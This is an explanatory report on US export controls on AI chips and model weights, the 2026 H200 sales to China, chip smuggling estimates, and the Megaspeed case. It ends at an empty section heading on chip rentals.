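# Export controls, safety testing and the competition between US and Chinese AI developers

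## How export controls work and where US and Chinese AI developers stand

Most of the leading AI developers work in the United States or China. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China through export controls, rules that require a government license before certain goods, software or technology can reach foreign countries or persons. Chips matter because developers build a model by running it over huge amounts of data while a program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Whoever controls the supply of these chips has some control over who can build those models, though people disagree about how much.

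The US government first controlled exports of chips and the machines that make them, then extended the controls to some models in January 2025. Chinese developers have published many of their best models for anyone to download. Governments also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and this testing has become hard to separate from the export controls.

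### When an export needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its guide for exporters starts with the facts of a transaction: what is being exported, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The item must first be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Everything in the United States can fall under them, as can US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made goods. However, *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes "published" software, with a few exceptions. Software counts as published if it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance by posting it on the internet. The exclusion is older than today's AI models, and it covers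 a model whose developer publishes the weights.

The exporter then classifies the item on the Commerce Control List. For AI chips, the classification depends on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates that a chip belongs to the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it also has enough performance per unit of area. The H100, a data-center chip from the US company Nvidia, has a TPP of close to 16,000.

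Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's classification together with its destination, recipient or use, and sometimes on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. If a license is required and no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. A presumption of denial means that the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. The BIS release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the use of both for advanced chip factories in China.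 Suppliers faced a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owned the plant and case-by-case review if a multinational did. Officials can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items.

BIS can also target individual companies. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled items without a license, and the listing binds everyone who deals in those items. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approves each addition. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for named transactions without any public rule. According to BIS, the letter states which items or activities it covers and how officials will review applications, and ignoring it carries the same penalties as any other violation. Nvidia disclosed such a letter about its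 A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, some weeks before the public rule. The method is attractive because it is fast, but competitors and the public may learn of a restriction only if the recipient discloses it.

Exports include more than shipments abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An AI company can therefore need a license to share such technology or code with some of its own engineers. In its 2025 control on model weights, BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States and 18 partner destinations from this requirement.

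The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that US companies design. The rule applies if a foreign-made item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. BIS counts testing equipment as essential. This gives the United States jurisdiction over chips that other countries make and sell to one another, although the exporter must still determine separately whether a particular sale needs a license.

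This scheme is poorly suited to remote access, which means using chips or models over a network without taking possession of them. A company that rents computing power abroad receives no chip. BIS asked for public comment on the risk from such rentals in October 2023.

### The controls of 2022 to 2025

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed license requirements on exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials argued that the chips could help China design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". But the chip controls also covered civilian buyers, and in 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", the joint development of civilian and military technology.

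Nvidia responded to the first rule by making chips for China with slower links to other chips, which kept them under the limit. The October 2023 revision, summarized in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023), dropped link speed as a criterion and added the test of performance for a given area. It also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign branches. In the text of the rule, BIS (2023) responded to a constituent's warning, forwarded by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the controls shut out. BIS said it shared the concern about unilateral US controls and kept them as focused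 as it could.

Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced chip controls on certain countries with a worldwide system. Earlier controls were based on the danger that even small numbers of chips could pose in hostile hands. With the new rule, BIS also sought to control where anyone could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

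| Destination | Advanced chips | Most advanced closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for companies based there that certified certain conditions | No license for companies based there that met security conditions |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national allocation, then denial | Presumption of denial, with an exception for companies based in the United States or a partner |
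| China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The national allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count against it, and data-center operators that passed a security review could install more. US companies that wanted a single authorization to build around the world had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described the purpose as keeping "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. This aim is broader than denying weapons to an army, and harder to judge because it depends on which country is ahead in AI.

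The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to disregard it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on US companies and the offense to dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. Officials promised to share US technology with trusted countries, keep it from adversaries and maintain "global AI dominance". The bureau formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The earlier controls on China stayed in force throughout. Officials who want the world to build on American chips have a reason to sell them widely, but they may also want to slow China down.

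### The attempt to control model weights

The Diffusion Rule also introduced a license requirement for the weights of closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The requirement also covered foreign models trained on chips made with US technology. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for ability but conceded that better measures might appear. The rule was this strict because weights are a file that a thief needs to copy only once. The copies can't be recalled, and anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

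Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, stayed exempt from the license requirement. BIS knew of none at that time that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought they benefited small companies and let independent researchers examine the models' risks and work on defenses. Closed models no more capable than the best open one were also exempt, since an adversary would have no motive to steal them. Any developer's open model counted, so a strong enough Chinese release would have exempted US closed models of the same ability.

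*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exemptions of this kind left the control largely symbolic, because models such as DeepSeek and Qwen qualify automatically as published. This is a fair criticism of the rule's power to stop the spread of AI in general, but BIS had the narrower purpose of guarding the few closed models that were ahead of anything public. The exemptions did little to undermine that purpose as long as such a lead existed.

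### The developers

Three US companies lead the field in late 2026. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, which it trains on chips of its own design. All three keep their strongest models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's or a partner's service. OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of smaller models.

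The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, which limits what US suppliers may send it but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

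Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, although Alibaba has kept some of its largest closed, such as Qwen3-Max. US export law does not explain the difference from American developers, since it leaves them free to publish their weights. Commercial incentives probably explain more of it. A company in the lead can charge for access, and publishing the weights would give away an expensive asset along with the ability to monitor use or withdraw the model. A company that is behind gives up less by publishing and can win users who would otherwise never try its product, including foreign businesses that are unwilling to send their data to a Chinese server but willing to run a Chinese model on their own. The chip controls may also encourage open release, because a developer without enough chips to serve the world can let users run its models on their own hardware. A Chinese company that took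 the lead, or that needed the revenue, would have the same reasons to close its models as OpenAI has now.

Openness also limits what a safety test can do, because finding a danger after a model's weights are published comes too late to keep them private. The Diffusion Rule linked testing to export policy. Under it, the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have helped determine how capable the best open-weight model was, and the license requirement would have started from that level. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. A government could go further and require officials to examine a model before its developer releases it or offers it abroad. It could also publish unfavorable results to warn customers off a rival country's models, in which case it would matter a good deal whether the testers treated domestic models the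 same way. The US and Chinese governments might also agree on testing, since neither gains from a model that helps terrorists build a weapon, but each would need grounds to believe the other's results.

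## Selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and how Chinese developers train under the controls

The H200 is a data-center chip that Nvidia released in 2024, one generation older than the Blackwell chips it was selling to US developers at the start of 2026. Until January 2026, applications to sell it to Chinese customers faced a presumption of denial. BIS changed that policy after President Donald Trump said, following a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved buyers. The trade that followed was brief and rather small. The US government attached conditions to give US customers priority, and the Chinese government held back imports to keep its companies from depending on American chips.

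### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It left the H200 on the list of controlled items, so every sale to China still needs a license. It changed the review policy from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

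A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is easy to calculate from its datasheet. The regulations define TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each of these operations, the step neural networks repeat most, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers already count both when they state a chip's speed in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, so TPP is the published speed times the bit length of the numbers, without doubling again.

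Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. The trap is in a footnote, which says that this speed is "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros if they make up half of the data in a regular pattern. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraflops

989.5 × 16 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits the product is only 4,288, but BIS uses the highest value. The H200's score is therefore more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the most restricted class. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates 20,800 for AMD's competing MI325X chip, less than one percent under the new limit. BIS names both chips in the rule and seems to have set the limit so that both fall under it.

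| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, designed for China | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The second limit covers how fast a chip can read its memory, which TPP doesn't measure. A chip that answers users' questions has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. The H200 can read all 141 gigabytes of its memory in about 0.03 seconds. It has the same TPP as the older H100, but Nvidia says it can run some language models up to twice as fast because its memory is larger and faster. TPP therefore understates how useful the H200 is to a developer with many users.

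An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received since the product's launch. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips, assuming US sales of slightly under two million H200s and MI325Xs in the previous year. If all of them were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, compared with the 790 million that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years.

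Nvidia used to design weaker chips especially for China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* points out that the cap also rules out this approach for any chip that needs this license, because a chip with no US sales now has a cap of zero.

The exporter must also describe how the Chinese buyer will secure the chips and screen its own customers. Military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Such a buyer must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing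 an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, because the rule makes no exception for open release. BIS would probably struggle to enforce the promise once the chips are in a Chinese data center.

Finally, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment on US soil, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory measures whether the chips are as fast as stated in the application. It does not test AI models for safety, and nobody examines what the buyer later trains on the chips.

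TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, because exports to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country. It probably taxes them then, rather than when they leave, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Under the rule, a Chinese company may be able to get a license for H200s in Shanghai but will normally be refused one for its data center in Malaysia, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' branches abroad.

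### What reached China

The Chinese government had already shown with an earlier chip that it might reject what the US allowed Nvidia to sell. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but that summer it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to answer questions about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

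The H200 is a much better chip. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, an essay on a web forum, estimates that it is about six times as powerful. Still, China's initial response seemed similar. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, believed China was "rejecting" the chip.

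By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but no chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that these included chips sent to Hong Kong. The department had meanwhile approved three more buyers, including a unit of ZTE, a telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking US sanctions.

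Deliveries picked up in the autumn. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale.

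These numbers are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two unnamed sources believed. The sales figure is the more reliable guide to how much computing power China gained, because a listed company reported it to investors.

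On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. The halt may have had several causes. Beijing was blocking imports, BIS had just issued a stricter rule on chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

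Huang returned on November 23 and continued to defend licensed sales, but met opposition in Congress. When he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How Chinese developers train with fewer chips

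Chinese developers have been fairly open about their shortage of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Later that year DeepSeek published the technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. It had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell to China until the October 2023 revision of the export controls. The final training run took less than two months.

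V3 showed that good engineers can get a lot out of restricted hardware, and many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the effect of the slow links between chips by arranging the work so that chips spent less time waiting for data from one another. They also reduced the amount of calculation by building the model so that only a small part of it is active for each piece of text. But the report's well-known cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run. It left out the earlier experiments and the computing power needed to serve millions of users afterwards, both of which also require chips. A year later, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training.

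The other companies describe a similar situation. Moonshot also used H800s to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in July 2025. Its staff said American competitors had better chips and more of them. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of Chinese companies overtaking the leading US developers within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Lin said OpenAI and its peers could devote large amounts of computing power to research, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's.

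These statements call for some caution, because a company that is behind has a motive to blame the chips. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also have a motive to boast about how little they need, and their technical reports name the hardware. Lin's point is probably the most useful. A chip shortage may not prevent a single big training run, but it forces a developer to choose between trying new ideas and serving its existing users.

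The obvious alternative is Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next large model on Ascend chips, after the authorities encouraged it to, but failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, which means running the finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a failed chip, slow link or software bug can hold up the whole run. For inference, a few chips can usually serve a request on their own.

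Others have had more success training on Chinese chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own chips. In January 2026 Zhipu, by then on the Entity List, released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Large-scale training on Chinese chips is therefore possible, but neither case shows that an outside developer could switch to them without losing months. Huawei's engineers know their own chips better than any customer can, and training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a leading language model.

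### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese production vary widely and often come from people with a stake in the answer. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Huawei's manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Netherlands has never allowed the Dutch company ASML to sell those machines to China. The manufacturers also have trouble getting enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

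If Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, met its plan, the 600,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.5 billion, as much as 470,000 H200s. A full year of H200 sales at the US cap, which IAPS estimates at 890,000 chips, would have added nearly twice that. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and smuggled chips, which may be numerous. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The comparison also favors Huawei, because TPP measures a chip's peak speed and not how well its software lets developers use it.

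Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers do not see Huawei's chips as an equal substitute. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan (around $60,000) each. A quote for an eight-chip server in mainland China was about triple the price a year earlier. One purchase and one quote are weak evidence, and Beijing partly caused the shortage, as hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

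### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale that accounts for each test's difficulty. It then measures the time between a US model reaching a score and the first Chinese model matching it.

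A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than a difference in scores. Stanford University's AI Index (2025) used scores from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On that site, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from about 9 percent in January 2024 to under 2 percent in February 2025. The gap in ability could still be large, because most visitors to such a site ask fairly ordinary questions, and two models can both answer these well while one is much better at long programming tasks or research mathematics.

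Epoch's method has weaknesses too. Developers can train a model to score highly on well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in everyday use. A Chinese developer can also narrow the gap through distillation, by training on the outputs of a US model, which requires far less computing power than making the same discoveries independently. The estimate also covers only models the public can use. The leading US companies have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead may be longer than seven months. CAISI has published its own scores for Chinese models, based on different tests.

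A stable gap of about seven months does not show whether the controls work. Supporters can argue that China would have caught up without them, and critics can argue that seven months is too small a benefit for years of restrictions. Epoch's series begins after the first controls, so it cannot be used to compare the gap before and after them. The controls also take years to have their full effect. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on chips they could legally buy until late 2023, and those chips fall further behind with each new generation US developers install.

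### The argument over selling

People who want to restrict sales start from the claim that computing power largely determines who builds the best models. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. US and Chinese developers both say it is true and spend accordingly. Chips remain valuable even with more efficient methods like DeepSeek's, the usual counterexample, because a company with ten times as many chips can use the same methods and run ten times as many experiments. DeepSeek published its methods, so US developers could adopt them. The claim would look weaker if a Chinese company took the lead with a fraction of its competitors' chips, but none has.

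The case for restrictions also depends on American chips adding to China's supply, not just replacing Huawei's. In the short run they almost certainly add to it. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 in a Chinese data center is an extra chip. Nvidia's argument is about the longer run. Huang says bans hand Huawei a protected home market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. With guaranteed customers, Huawei earns money for research, and Chinese programmers get used to its software and fix its faults. Huawei could eventually sell to the rest of the world.

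This is a serious argument, but the events of 2026 weakened it. The US government offered Chinese companies a better chip than Huawei's, and Beijing protected Huawei's market anyway by keeping most of them from buying it. Nvidia could reply that Beijing would never have become so determined to do without American chips if the United States had not cut it off in 2022. That may well be right, and it would mean that the original controls did real harm, but lifting them now would not necessarily undo it. Beijing has learned that a US president can stop the supply at any time, and a license reviewed case by case is unlikely to persuade it otherwise.

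The same difficulty affects the claim that sales give the United States influence. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a January press release in which Kessler said H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips, and a developer with years of CUDA code can't easily switch to other chips. But this dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington might someday cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a reason to avoid depending on Nvidia. The argument that sales bring influence is stronger for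 countries that have no chipmaker like Huawei and less reason to fear a ban.

Another dispute is about whether making chips for China reduces the supply for US buyers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors tighter controls, argues that it does, because there is a shortage of HBM3e, the fast memory that both the H200 and the newer B200 use. An H200 needs six stacks of this memory and a B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. As each B200 has more than twice the TPP, every H200 made for China would deprive US customers of about 1.7 times its own processing performance. This assumes that memory manufacturers can't increase production at all, which is too strict over a year or two but reasonable for a few months. If IFP is right, Nvidia could not truthfully certify that its exports delay no US orders. And if there really are 600,000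 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, neither country is using their memory, which could have gone into some 450,000 B200s.

IAPS concludes that nobody can feasibly control what Chinese buyers do with the chips, and that sales would end up helping military users whom the rule excludes. The rule offers little reassurance, because it relies on descriptions and promises that the exporter collects from the buyer. Supporters of the sales could answer that an army needs far fewer chips than a leading AI developer and will get them anyway, through smugglers or from Huawei. That is probably true of many military uses, but it also weakens the original case for the controls, which US officials justified mainly by pointing to China's military. The case would then rest mostly on the aim of staying ahead in AI.

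Nvidia's argument would be stronger if outside developers began to train leading models on Huawei chips, if Huawei's production kept doubling despite the controls on chipmaking equipment, or if customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia started to choose Ascend over Nvidia. The case for restrictions would be stronger if the gap grew as US developers moved to newer chips, or if the Chinese companies that received H200s pulled ahead of those that didn't. The comparison between Chinese companies is the most promising, because they work under the same laws and hire from the same universities. But ten thousand chips each may be too few to make a clear difference, and the companies Beijing allowed to import them may already have been the strongest.

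Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from these sales in one quarter, and at the hearing in December the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting the company's profits ahead of national security. The US government collects its tariff on the same chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to get when Chinese companies can't bid for them. Amodei may sincerely believe that China's access to chips is dangerous, and Huang that the bans are a mistake, but each would also lose business under the policy the other supports.

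## Smuggled and rented chips, and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have always had ways to use Nvidia's best chips besides licensed sales. A smuggler can buy them for a supposed customer in a country such as Malaysia, where exporters did not need a license until recently, and send them on to China. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data center and use them over the internet. Smuggling has always broken US law, while renting was generally legal until November 19, 2026.

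### How many chips smugglers bring in

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues at the firm say they consistently see more chips leave the supply chain than data centers outside China report installing. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run around a million of them, more than the 890,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold to China in a year under the January rule. It would run fewer of the newer Blackwell chips.

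This subtraction can easily go wrong, because a chip is also missing from the count if it is in a warehouse or in a data center whose owner doesn't report it. The firm relies partly on private sources and keeps much of the detail for subscribers, so outsiders can't check the total.

Anyone can check the trade statistics that the firm offers as evidence. The value of the servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Licensed H200s may add to the gap, since Nvidia has to send them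 from Taiwan through the United States.

Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, even with cheap servers included. Only AI servers, which usually hold eight chips, cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. This is good evidence that the servers contain AI chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because Malaysia has many data centers that could buy such servers legally. The price is most useful as evidence where Chinese customs also recorded the goods arriving.

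The firm finds at least $11 billion of this trade in the public figures for 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Even if every server went to China, these chips would account for perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that the public figures don't cover. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

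Criminal cases involve fewer chips but show how smugglers work. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that its government valued at $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. The prosecutors allege that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. If so, a seller that counts the machines in a customer's data center can still fail to notice that its chips have been diverted.

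### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia relied on such checks in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips to rent out computing power. In 2025 Nvidia said it had investigated Megaspeed itself and found no reason to believe the company had diverted chips. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia are now reported to be worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), which would buy several hundred thousand chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the chips went to China.

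On November 24 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the Malaysian companies were involved in diversion. BIS can list a company without proving its case in court, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

The affair reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because he had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset and says he gave her no confidential information. What Nvidia knew about its customer matters more for export controls. In May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and joked that nobody could carry away a two-ton server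 rack in a backpack. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

*6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huang defending his record: "I made statements that were truthful." His 2025 claim in Taipei that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion was too strong, because Singapore had brought its fraud charges three months earlier. He may still have believed that no chips were being diverted.

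His defense is that Nvidia did not know. Under the export regulations, though, a seller that willfully avoids the facts may still count as knowing them. Senators therefore want to see any letters the Commerce Department sent Nvidia about Megaspeed, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia would find it much harder to plead ignorance if it kept selling after officials had warned it. If they gave no warning, the senators would have as much reason to question the department. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. A Justice Department official has said that the agency has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

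### Why Chinese companies could rent chips

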